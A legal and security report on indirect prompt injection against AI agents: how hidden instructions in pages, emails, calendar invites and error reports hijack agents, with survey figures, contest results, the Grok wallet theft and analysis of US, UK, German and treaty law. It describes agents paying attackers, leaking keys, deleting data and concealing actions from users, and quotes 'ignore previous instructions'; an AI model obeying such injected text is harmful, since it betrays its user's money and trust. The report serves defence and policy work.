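# Cross-border enforcement against attacks on AI agents

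## How can a web page in one country hijack an AI agent in another?

An AI agent uses a language model to take actions on a user's behalf, such as browsing websites, sending email or making payments. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a page, message or file that an agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) credits early work by Kai Greshake and colleagues, who demonstrated the attack on applications built around language models in 2023. Security companies have since found planted instructions on live websites.

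The attacker, the page, the agent and the victim can easily each be in a different country, while police powers mostly stop at the border. Enforcement therefore depends on criminal law, on treaties about evidence and extradition, and largely on whether private companies will remove content when asked.

### Why an agent can mistake a page for its user

An agent that reads a hostile page can do more damage than a plain chatbot that gives a bad answer, because the agent can do some of the things its user can. In the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser, the agent views pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). If the user has logged in to a mailbox or a payment account there, the agent can use it too. The agent provider is the company that builds the agent and offers it to users. The operator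 is the business or person that puts the agent to work and gives it access to accounts and data. Someone using a browser agent at home is both operator and user.

A web page can hijack an agent because the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the page the agent has just fetched all reach the language model as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) notes that the same layers of the model process all of it, with no hard boundary between the user's instructions and a stranger's text.

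Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the contents of the form as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next token from the text so far. Developers can mark a document as data or train the model to give less weight to orders inside it, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish instructions from data. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a system to score job applications. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the system to approve it, and the system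 may comply. Security engineers call a privileged program that an outsider can steer in this way a "confused deputy", and David C describes language models as "inherently confusable".

### From planting to loss

The attacker first writes the instructions in ordinary language. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, describes a live page whose source code contained a payment link, the sum of $5,000 and directions for completing the transfer. It does not report that any agent paid.

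Next, the attacker usually hides the text so that a person who opens the page to check it will see nothing odd. The page that Sewani found had the text in an HTML comment, a note in the source code that browsers do not display. Other sites make the text one pixel high, match its colour to the background or place it far off the edge of the screen. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found that about 70 percent of planted instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never show.

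The attacker can then wait for an agent to come across the page, or lure agents to it. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site disguised as documentation for a Python software library. Its makers filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the library would probably find it, and ten repositories on the code-sharing platform GitHub linked to this and similar sites. The site's hidden text presented buying a $3 licence as the routine fix for a programming error.

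The attack may still fail at this point, because the model may not follow the injection on the page. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes between a page containing an injection and a model following it. The distinction also matters for the law, since in a failed attempt someone wrote the injection but there is no victim. When Zscaler, a security company, gave 26 models a payment tool with no spending limit and sent them to the fake documentation site in a sealed test environment, four of them paid.

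If the agent follows the web page's instructions, it acts with the user's access. The payment company receives an order from the account holder's session, and nobody has stolen a password. The user may learn of the loss only from a bank statement.

So far the attacker has owned the website. Site operators did plant most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, at 78.4 percent. Another 20.1 percent were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.4 percent were in user comments. These shares are a poor guide to where thieves operate, because many site operators were trying to protect their text from automated copying or to detect bots, and the researchers searched the public web, not email or private documents.

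An attacker without a website needs only a place to put text that an agent will read. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) lists emails, shared documents and GitHub comments among the possible places. A product review would also work. Email also lets the attacker choose the victim. On October 22, 2026, Sublime Security observed a campaign of false invoices for around $88,000, addressed mostly to financial controllers. The messages looked like ordinary invoice fraud to a human reader but also carried invisible instructions for any agent that processed them, according to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026).

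Enforcers deal with different companies depending on whether the attacker sets up a site or posts on someone else's. An attacker who sets up a site chooses the hosting provider, the company whose servers store it, and may choose one that ignores complaints. A shopping site or code platform where an attacker posts a hostile review or file is usually an innocent business. It has its own reasons to delete the item, can do so without removing anything else, and may have records of the account that posted it.

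### Will better engineering end the problem?

If agents became immune to prompt injection, there would be little need for laws against it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that complete immunity may be impossible, and that even perfect separation of instructions from data would not provide it. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The claim of approval contains no instruction to filter out. An agent can't ignore all such claims without delaying genuine refunds, but if it accepts them it will pay false ones.

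Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove this trade-off by comparing two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. The payment is proper in one, and an attacker has forged the same appearance in the other. The agent cannot tell them apart, so it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the proper payment with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. The result is conditional, as they state. They do not prove that such a pair of situations exists for every agent, and a reliable check, such as a telephone call to the department head, would remove the ambiguity.

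In one experiment, an attacking model wrote emails to an AI assistant whose user had asked it only to read mail. The attacker revised the emails after each failure, in three separate runs of up to 15 rounds. It got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for emails without this revision. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it lower in the thread. The assistant's standing instructions told it to send mail without asking whenever that seemed appropriate, so the 96.7 percent figure applies to a rather permissive set-up.

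Newer models do better on the standard tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, failed in all 129 test scenarios when one added safeguard scanned incoming text and another blocked dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, 3.7 percent of attacks succeeded. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases, down from 5.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic called its Mythos 5.1 model its most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

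This progress makes the title of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paper sound too gloomy for a well-designed payment agent. A provider can require the user to confirm every transfer to a new recipient. But each confirmation makes the agent less convenient, and many agents will run on older models or with the safeguards off. Even if only one visit in a thousand ended in a payment, a page that drew 100,000 visits from agents would have 100 victims. OpenAI itself considers prompt injection, like online scams aimed at people, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

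### The worked case

Suppose an attacker in country A rents a server in country B and buys a domain name from a registrar in country C. The attacker puts up a page of supplier reviews with hidden payment instructions. A user in country D asks an agent to research suppliers. The agent, which runs on its provider's servers in country E, reads the page and sends $5,000 from the user's account to the attacker. The case is invented, but the sum and the hidden instructions match the page that Sewani found.

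| Country | Who is there | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| A | The attacker | The author of the instructions and, after the payment, the $5,000 |
| B | The hosting provider | The server with the page, and any record of who uploaded it and which machines fetched it |
| C | The registrar | The domain name's registration, and the details that the buyer gave |
| D | The user, who is also the operator and the victim | The payment account and the loss |
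| E | The agent provider | The servers that run the agent, and any log of what it read and did |

Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to apply its law to conduct, including some conduct abroad. D may be able to treat what the attacker did in A as an offence if D's law covers planting instructions for an agent. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to arrest, search or seize. It normally ends at the border, so police from D cannot walk into a data centre in B and take the server.

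D needs other states' help to gather evidence abroad and put the attacker on trial. It can request the hosting provider's records in B or the agent provider's logs in E through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence for it. To try the attacker, D would ask A for extradition, the surrender of a suspect to another state. Dual criminality can obstruct both kinds of request. Under this rule, a state will extradite a suspect, and often will provide legal assistance, only if the conduct is a crime in both countries.

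Takedown means removing the content or cutting off the server or domain name that people and agents use to reach it. The hosting provider in B can delete the page, and the registrar in C can suspend the name. Either company may act on a complaint, long before any court considers the matter. Takedown protects later visitors but does not return the $5,000.

### The difference from ordinary hacking

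In a conventional break-in, the attacker connects to the victim's computer, perhaps through a chain of other machines, and uses a stolen password or a software flaw. Investigators can start from the victim's machine and try to trace the connection back. In the worked case, the attacker uploaded a page to B, possibly months earlier, and the agent in E fetched it, so there is no such connection to trace. The computer in D may hold nothing useful to investigators except the user's own request. The page and the payment link the attacker to the victim, and companies outside D hold most of the records of both.

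The attacker doesn't need to know that the victim exists, either. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) points out that a single malicious page can affect many users and systems. Scam websites have had the same reach for decades, but they have to persuade people, in a language they read and with a story they believe. Hidden instructions only have to work on a model, and agents for users in dozens of countries may run on the same one. The page in B could take $5,000 from one person in each of thirty countries, and the police in each country would have a single, fairly small complaint about a foreign website.

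## How often are these attacks seen, and how much harm have they done?

Researchers have found thousands of planted instructions on public websites and have hijacked agents thousands of times in tests. Confirmed thefts are much rarer. In the best documented one, in May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency worth at least $150,000 from a wallet linked to an AI agent, and most of it was later returned. Police have more to investigate after a theft than after a failed attempt or a laboratory test, so it matters whether a figure counts thefts, attempts or tests.

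### Planted instructions on the web

Khodayari and colleagues made the largest published count of planted instructions. They took about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and searched 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then checked the matches, because the same phrases turn up in tutorials and news articles about the attack. That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000, from only 285 sites. Results from two search services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 sites.

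Very few of the authors wanted secrets. The table gives the purposes that the researchers inferred; some instructions appear under more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting text or personal data from automated copying | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the agent's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
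| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | 10 |

There is no category for payments at all. The most common wording, with 3,504 copies, told the AI to return random numbers.

In April 2026 Google published a similar search of several monthly editions of the same archive, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. Software picked out pages with well-known attack phrases, Google's Gemini model judged the intent of each, and people reviewed the results. Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of cases, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Most of what it found was crude. One attempt at data theft was plainly a site author's experiment, and Google thought that hidden commands to delete a user's files were unlikely to work. It saw little use of the better techniques that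 security researchers had published in 2025, but it expects attacks to become more common and more skilled.

Security companies have searched for hostile pages but have not measured how common they are. They also sell protection against what they find, and their language tends to be stronger than Google's. Sewani lists ten live pages, including ones that instruct agents to reveal an API key (a password that programs use), delete what looks like a backup directory, or go to a donation link. Others instruct agents to write a poem about corn or repeat the word "cows". Sewani calls the $5,000 payment page a weapon ready for use, and infers from wording shared across domains that organised toolmakers are involved.

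The shared wording is weak evidence of coordination. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of all planted instructions, including the pranks and the defensive ones, so people may be copying each other. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and concluded that neither team had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

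Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases in March 2026 and counted 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing the instructions. The most elaborate page advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. It repeated the instruction in several languages and assembled part of the text only after the page loaded, with a delay long enough to outlast the first security scan. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on an advertising checker in actual use. Across all its detections, 28.6 percent aimed to produce irrelevant output, 14.2 percent to destroy data and 9.5 percent to get past content moderation. Unit 42 does not give the totals behind these percentages.

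Zscaler found two campaigns that look more like ordinary crime. One was the fake software documentation with its $3 licence. The other was an imitation of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text instructing AI systems to rank it as the official site. None of the 26 models Zscaler tested accepted the fake when they were also shown the real DeBank site. Without the real site, one model accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and a different model accepted it when it appeared alone.

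Adding these lists together would count some pages twice. Both Unit 42 and Sewani list the $5,000 page. Unit 42 also reported a site selling running shoes as a single case in March, and Zscaler's report includes the same site among those connected to the ten GitHub repositories. The site was therefore part of a larger operation, which neither a victim nor a local police force could have seen from the page itself.

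### Where the pages are and who wrote them

Site operators planted most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. More than half of the affected pages carried the instruction in an HTTP header, a line that the server sends before the page. A visitor who posts a comment normally cannot write there, so such an instruction usually comes from whoever runs the site or someone who has broken into it.

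Google, Sewani, Unit 42 and Zscaler do not break down their findings by the country of the server or the author, so nobody can tell from them how often a case would cross a border. Unit 42 reports that 73.2 percent of the affected pages had addresses ending in .com, followed by .dev with 4.3 percent and .org with 4.0 percent, but people anywhere can buy such names, so the endings do not identify the country.

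The Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler cases do show that the attackers rely on well-known companies. The payment links lead to PayPal or Stripe, and the attacker in the Zscaler case kept the repositories on GitHub. In the worked case, an attacker in A who used such a payment link would have left account details with a large company that answers to courts, even if the hosting provider in B ignored every letter.

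The surveys also miss a good deal. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. A search for stock phrases will not find an attack that avoids them, such as a forged approval, or one that encodes its text, as the "military glasses" page did. The archive data ends in February 2026. A survey of pages cannot show how many agents visited a page or what they did there.

### How often agents give way

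Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing planted instructions. When the models received pages as plain text, smaller ones followed the instructions in up to 8 percent of trials. The rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the pages kept their structure, which helps a model recognise that a line comes from a comment or a header. So the typical planted instruction on the web today usually fails.

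Skilled attackers do better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest with $40,000 in prizes, run by Gray Swan with AI companies and government institutes. The 464 contestants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent email, and the contestant had a harmful goal, such as making the agent mark a notice about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing without giving the user any hint of it.

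Contestants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2 percent. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called software tools, for example to handle email or shopping (4.8 percent), than against those that operated a computer screen (3.1 percent) or wrote code (2.5 percent). Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

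Unlike a stranger with a website, the contestants could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. But the 3.2 percent also includes the contestants' failed drafts, and an attacker needs to publish only the version that works. When the organisers reran attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half succeeded again on the same model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A page that an attacker has tested in advance could therefore hijack much more than 3.2 percent of the agents that visit it.

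Those models date from 2025, and the later figures for Opus 5 are better. But newer agents are still vulnerable to attacks that begin with useful help. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built 56 simulated workplaces and a set of fraudulent help sites. Each site first gave the agent five pieces of correct, checkable advice, then presented a harmful act, such as sending a signed letter to an outsider, as the next necessary step. Three coding agents carried out the harmful act in 71.4 percent of the workplaces on average, compared with 14.3 to 48.2 percent for ordinary injections in the same workplaces. The rate for OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 25.0 percent with no earlier advice to 85.7 percent after five pieces of correct advice.

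Xu and colleagues tried the attack up to twice in each workplace and counted it as successful if either try worked. The attacker also has to know the victim's procedures beforehand, so the method is better suited to targeting a chosen company than to catching any agent that happens to come across it. They also stopped the attack by giving agents standing instructions to check where each sensitive action came from, whether the task needed it and whether the company allowed it. With these instructions, the two agents they tested never complied with the fraud and still finished their work.

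Tests on real organisations are rarer. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes one by the company Tenet Security. Programmers use a service called Sentry to collect error reports from their software. Anyone can send it a false report using a key that Sentry's customers publish in their web pages. Tenet showed that coding agents would read commands in such a report and run them with the programmer's access. It confirmed the weakness against more than 100 real targets, with a success rate of 85 percent, and found 2,388 organisations exposed to it. These were researchers' demonstrations, and Muncaster reports no theft.

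### Tools for sale and recent incidents

Criminals who can't write prompt injections themselves can now rent tools that do it. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools on sale in closed criminal forums in 2026 that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month, so one $5,000 theft would pay for about 33 months.

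Two of the products would make an investigator's work harder. The calendar invitation appears in the victim's calendar without anyone accepting it. It contains instructions for the agent to upload financial data and then delete the instructions, which would remove the main evidence from the victim's side. Sellers also plan to put instructions into advertisements that load on other people's pages, so the owner of the page might know nothing about the attack.

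Proofpoint, an email security company, had not seen criminals use hidden instructions regularly or on a large scale. It suspects that they have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people is still profitable. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) publicised the tools more widely, but it relied on Proofpoint's research and so does not independently confirm the company's findings.

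Much of the later news concerns coding agents. On August 30, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that agents had installed such code inside corporate networks. The researchers examined llms.txt files, which websites publish to guide language models, and found that those on 120 domains referred to things nobody had claimed. A criminal could claim one and wait for agents to fetch whatever it offered. On October 26, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, reported a similar danger from AGENTS.md, a file in which programmers leave directions for coding agents. The false-invoice campaign that Sublime Security observed four days earlier was sent by email, so none of the web surveys would have found it.

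### Confirmed losses

The theft of May 2026 involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions. Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first sent the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer functions. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code on X, and the two agents together transferred 3 billion tokens of the currency DRB. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000.

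Bankr says about 80 percent of the money came back and the rest is in dispute, which leaves perhaps $30,000 to $40,000 unreturned. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* cites reports that the attacker kept some of the tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw. This is a borderline case of indirect prompt injection, because the attacker addressed the agents in a public post instead of waiting for one to come across a page. It is also unclear who the victim was, since Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI, which makes Grok, administered the wallet.

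This theft became known partly because anyone can inspect transfers on a public blockchain. Bank and card payments are not public, and even a blockchain record can be ambiguous. The wallet used in the fake documentation campaign that Zscaler described had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier attacks. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the exact amount requested would not prove that an agent had made it.

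Some victims probably never find out that their agent was attacked. Most of the successful attacks in the contest left no hint in the agent's final answer, and a user who sees a $3 software licence on a statement may assume that the agent needed it. The small number of confirmed losses is therefore a poor estimate of the true number, but nothing published so far supports a high estimate.

Google, Sewani, Unit 42 and Zscaler mention no arrest, charge or conviction connected to the pages they found. They wrote for people who defend computer systems, so the omission is weak evidence of what police and prosecutors have done.

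## Is planting instructions for someone else's AI agent a crime?

Taking $5,000 by planting instructions for someone else's agent is very probably a crime in the United States, Britain and Germany, but prosecutors would find it easier to prove fraud than hacking. Hacking laws mostly punish people for getting into a computer without permission, and the attacker in the worked case only put a page on a rented server. Fraud depends instead on whether someone dishonestly gained money at another person's expense. If a page only biases an agent's summary or moves a shop up its ranking, there may be no offence.

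### US hacking law and the attacker who never logs in

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), contains three offences that could apply. Each concerns a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any machine connected to the internet.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Difficulty in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded authorized access, and so obtained information | The attacker never logged in to the victim's account, and received money, not information |
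| (a)(4) | The defendant gained the same kind of access knowingly and with intent to defraud, and by doing so furthered the fraud and obtained something of value | The intent and the $5,000 are there, but the access is doubtful |
| (a)(5)(A) | The defendant knowingly caused the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally caused damage without authorization | No access is necessary, but a payment may not count as damage |

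Khanna, a student at Cornell University, argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that the Act does not cover attacks like this. The argument relies on the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren was a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but the rules allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to get into that database and his reasons made no difference. The test, which the Court called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", is whether a person can get into a given part of a computer.

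Khanna argues that an indirect prompt injection lets an attacker steal without anyone technically accessing anything off limits. The attacker writes on their own page, and the agent is entitled both to read that page and to use the victim's account. He adds that the agent has no guilty mind, so its own acts cannot meet the Act's requirement of intent.

The guilty-mind argument is weak because prosecutors would charge the attacker and would have to prove only the attacker's intent. The argument from *Van Buren* is better, but that case involved an insider with a valid login, whereas the attacker in country A has no permission to use the victim's payment account for any purpose. A court would have to decide whether the agent's use of the account counts as the attacker's.

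### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection already gives lawyers a model for an attack made of text. The attacker types into a form that is open to everybody, but the legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Khanna quotes, regards the attack as "unauthorized and illegal". In Kerr's view, computer trespass depends on shared norms about the proper way into a system, and everyone understands that a web form is not meant for commanding the database. By the same reasoning, planting instructions in a page of supplier reviews is not a proper way to operate a reader's bank account through their AI agent.

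An older case supports this. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It got in partly through an email program and a directory service that accepted messages from strangers. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, reasoning that he had used the email program and the directory service for something unrelated to their intended function. The worm entered the computers without any further action from Morris, but the court still treated the access as his.

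Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, also draws the comparison with SQL injection in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024). He writes about users who talk a chatbot into producing something forbidden, such as malicious code. He argues that the model's restrictions are a gate made of code, and that a user who deliberately defeats them with a crafted prompt has gained access without authorization. He also argues that the user obtains information even if the model composed it on the spot. He concedes that Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump" is hard to apply here, because nobody knows how good a model's restrictions must be to count as a barrier.

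This argument only partly supports the prosecution in the worked case. Kilovaty's user types directly into the model and receives the answer, while the attacker in A does neither. His argument fits best if the page gets past a filter that the agent provider built to stop injections. If the agent has no such filter, there is hardly a barrier to defeat, and the law would protect careful operators better than careless ones. Kilovaty also treats *Van Buren* as a test of technological gates, but the Court left open in a footnote whether limits in contracts and policies could count too.

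SQL injection also differs from the worked case in that the attacker sends commands to the victim's server, whereas here the agent came to the attacker. A hostile script in a web page is a closer match, since it runs when someone visits and acts with their login. In 2005 Samy Kamkar put one in his profile on the social network MySpace. Anyone who viewed the profile while logged in added him as a friend and copied the script to their own profile, and within a day it had spread to more than a million accounts. California prosecuted him even though his victims had come to his page, and in 2007 he pleaded guilty under a state law against introducing a "computer contaminant". The case is an imperfect guide, because a guilty plea sets no precedent and Kamkar's script was computer code in the ordinary sense.

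### Causing someone else's agent to act

Prosecutors can address whose access it was more directly through section 2(b) of title 18. Under that section, a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is guilty as a principal if the act would be an offence had that person, or someone else, done it directly. If the attacker had personally opened the victim's account and sent the $5,000, that would plainly have been access without authorization and, with the intent to defraud, an offence under (a)(4). The attacker wilfully caused the same transfer through the agent.

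Courts have long applied section 2(b) to people who act through an innocent intermediary, such as an accountant who files a return without knowing that the figures are false. The intermediary's innocence is no defence for the person who used them. This answers both of Khanna's points, because the attacker has the guilty mind and cannot rely on the agent's permission.

The defence would reply that the victim's own agent used the victim's own permission, so there was no unauthorized access for anyone to cause. It could add that tricking an authorized user has long been a different crime. When a caller talks a bank clerk into making a transfer, the clerk uses the bank's computer, but prosecutors ordinarily charge the caller with fraud. If every such trick counted as hacking, most online scams would too. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court was wary of a reading that would criminalize a great deal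 of everyday computer use. That concern has less force when the defendant is a thief, and section 2(b) seems to be the best route to a hacking conviction, but a court could go either way. Neither Khanna nor Kilovaty cites a case in which a court has applied the Act to prompt injection.

### Damage without access

Prosecutors don't have to prove access under (a)(5)(A). Khanna questions whether ordinary language counts as "a program, information, code, or command", and whether the attacker caused a transmission to the victim's computer when the agent itself decided what to do. His doubt about language seems weak, because a sentence is information. As for transmission, the agent does request the page, but so does a browser that picks up malware from a website. And since the attacker wrote the page to make agents follow its instructions, it would be odd to treat an agent's doing so as breaking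 the chain of causation.

The harder requirement is damage, which the Act defines as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. If an agent obeyed the page Sewani found with instructions to delete a backup directory, its operator would lose data, and the offence would fit well. A payment fits less well, because the bank's records would correctly show that $5,000 left the account. A prosecutor might argue that the hijacked agent is itself a system whose integrity the attacker impaired. That reading is plausible, but it would also cover harmless instructions, such as a page that made an agent write a poem about corn.

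### Why fraud fits a payment better

The federal wire fraud statute, section 1343 of title 18, requires prosecutors to prove a scheme to obtain money or property by deceit, and an electronic communication across state or national borders to carry it out. They don't have to prove access or damage. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years, compared with five for a first offence under (a)(4). In the worked case, the page and the payment order both crossed borders, and the money went where the attacker wanted.

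Prosecutors also do not have to prove that a victim relied on the lie or lost money, as the Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999). But the lie must be material, meaning that it could influence whoever makes the decision. A defence lawyer would point out that the decision-maker here was software, but the scheme deprived the user of money.

It is less certain that the page contained a lie, because "Send $5,000 to this account" is an order, and an order is neither true nor false. Prosecutors would have to argue that the page falsely implied that the payment was part of the user's task. The fake software documentation that Zscaler described is an easier case, because it falsely presented a $3 licence as the normal fix for an error.

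A 2025 ruling suggests that this could fail. Avraham Eisenberg had taken about $110 million from Mango Markets, an automated cryptocurrency platform, by driving up the price of his own collateral and borrowing against it. A jury convicted him, but a federal judge in New York acquitted him of wire fraud, finding too little evidence that he had made any false representation to the platform. Its software lent to anyone with enough collateral. An attacker could likewise argue that the agent only did what its software allowed. But Eisenberg was a customer using a service open to him, while the attacker in A was a stranger passing off an order as part of someone else's work. If the text was invisible to people, that would help prove the deceit.

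### The same case in Britain and Germany

The British hacking law is broader than the American one. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing "a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The attacker doesn't have to log in or have a particular computer in mind. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control that kind of access and no consent from someone who does. The user in D consented to the agent searching for suppliers, but not to a stranger using it to pay himself.

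British courts have also paid more attention to what kind of access the owner allowed. In 1999, the House of Lords decided a case about an American Express employee who was allowed to view some customer accounts but had looked at others. The Lords held that her access to those other accounts was unauthorised, although she had permission to view data of the same kind.

The maximum sentence for unauthorised access is two years, or five if the purpose was a further serious offence such as fraud. Section 3 of the Act covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program or the reliability of data, and carries a maximum of ten years. The High Court interpreted reliability broadly in a 2002 case brought by the United States against two men from Kazakhstan who had broken into the systems of the financial company Bloomberg. It held that a message recorded as coming from one person when it came from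 another made the data unreliable. That reasoning could apply to a forged earlier message from the user, the trick that worked best in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment.

British prosecutors would probably still choose fraud. Under the Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to gain money or cause a loss. The Act includes representations submitted to a system designed to respond to communications "with or without human intervention", because Parliament foresaw the argument that nobody can deceive a machine. The prosecution would still have to identify something false on the page.

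German law is structured differently but leads to a similar result. Ordinary fraud under section 263 of the Criminal Code requires a deceived human being, so in 1986 the legislature added section 263a on computer fraud. It punishes a person who, in order to gain unlawfully, damages another's property by influencing the result of a data processing operation. The methods it covers include using incorrect data and, as a catch-all, other unauthorised influence on the process. Planted payment instructions fit the catch-all well. The hacking offence in section 202a is narrower than the British one because the offender must overcome a specific protection against access. Someone who uses a web page to fool an unprotected agent may therefore not have committed it.

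A defendant could contest even a charge under section 263a. German courts often decide whether conduct was "unauthorised" by asking whether it would have deceived a human clerk doing the computer's job. No clerk would pay a stranger because of a line of white text on a white background saying to forget his instructions. If courts applied the test literally to agents, the crudest injections would be the hardest to punish. It would be more sensible to compare the agent to a clerk who receives a forged order in his employer's name, since the agent treats the injected text as a real instruction.

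### The offences in the two cybercrime treaties

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its parties to create a common set of offences in their own laws. The UN Cybercrime Convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires close equivalents. If both countries in a case have the same offence, the rule of dual criminality is easier to satisfy. The table matches the main harms to four of the offences.

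| If the agent obeys and... | Illegal access (Budapest 2, UN 7) | Data interference (Budapest 4, UN 9) | System interference (Budapest 5, UN 10) | Fraud (Budapest 8, UN 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sends a payment | Arguable | Weak | No | Yes |
| reveals a password | Arguable | No | No | Only if property is lost |
| deletes files | Arguable | Yes | If it seriously hinders a system | Only if the attacker seeks a gain |
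| produces nonsense | Weak | Weak | Rarely | No |
| gives a biased summary or ranking | Weak | Weak | No | Only if property is lost |

A charge of illegal access is arguable at best, because the Convention's explanatory report excludes merely sending an email or file to a computer from the meaning of access. An attacker who emails an injection has only sent an email, and one who publishes it on a page has not even sent anything to the computer. Prosecutors would therefore have to rely on what the agent did next. States may also limit the offence to people who get past security measures, as Germany has.

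Article 8 of the Budapest Convention avoids this problem because it doesn't require any person or machine to have believed anything. It covers causing a loss of property by "any input" of computer data or any interference with the functioning of a computer system, with dishonest intent to gain. The attacker entered text that changed what the agent did, and the victim lost $5,000.

Article 13 of the UN convention repeats these two methods and adds a third, deceiving a person through a computer system into doing something they would not otherwise do. An agent isn't a person, so the third method doesn't apply if the agent pays by itself. It could apply if the provider requires confirmation and the user approves the transfer because the agent, misled by the page, described the attacker as a genuine supplier.

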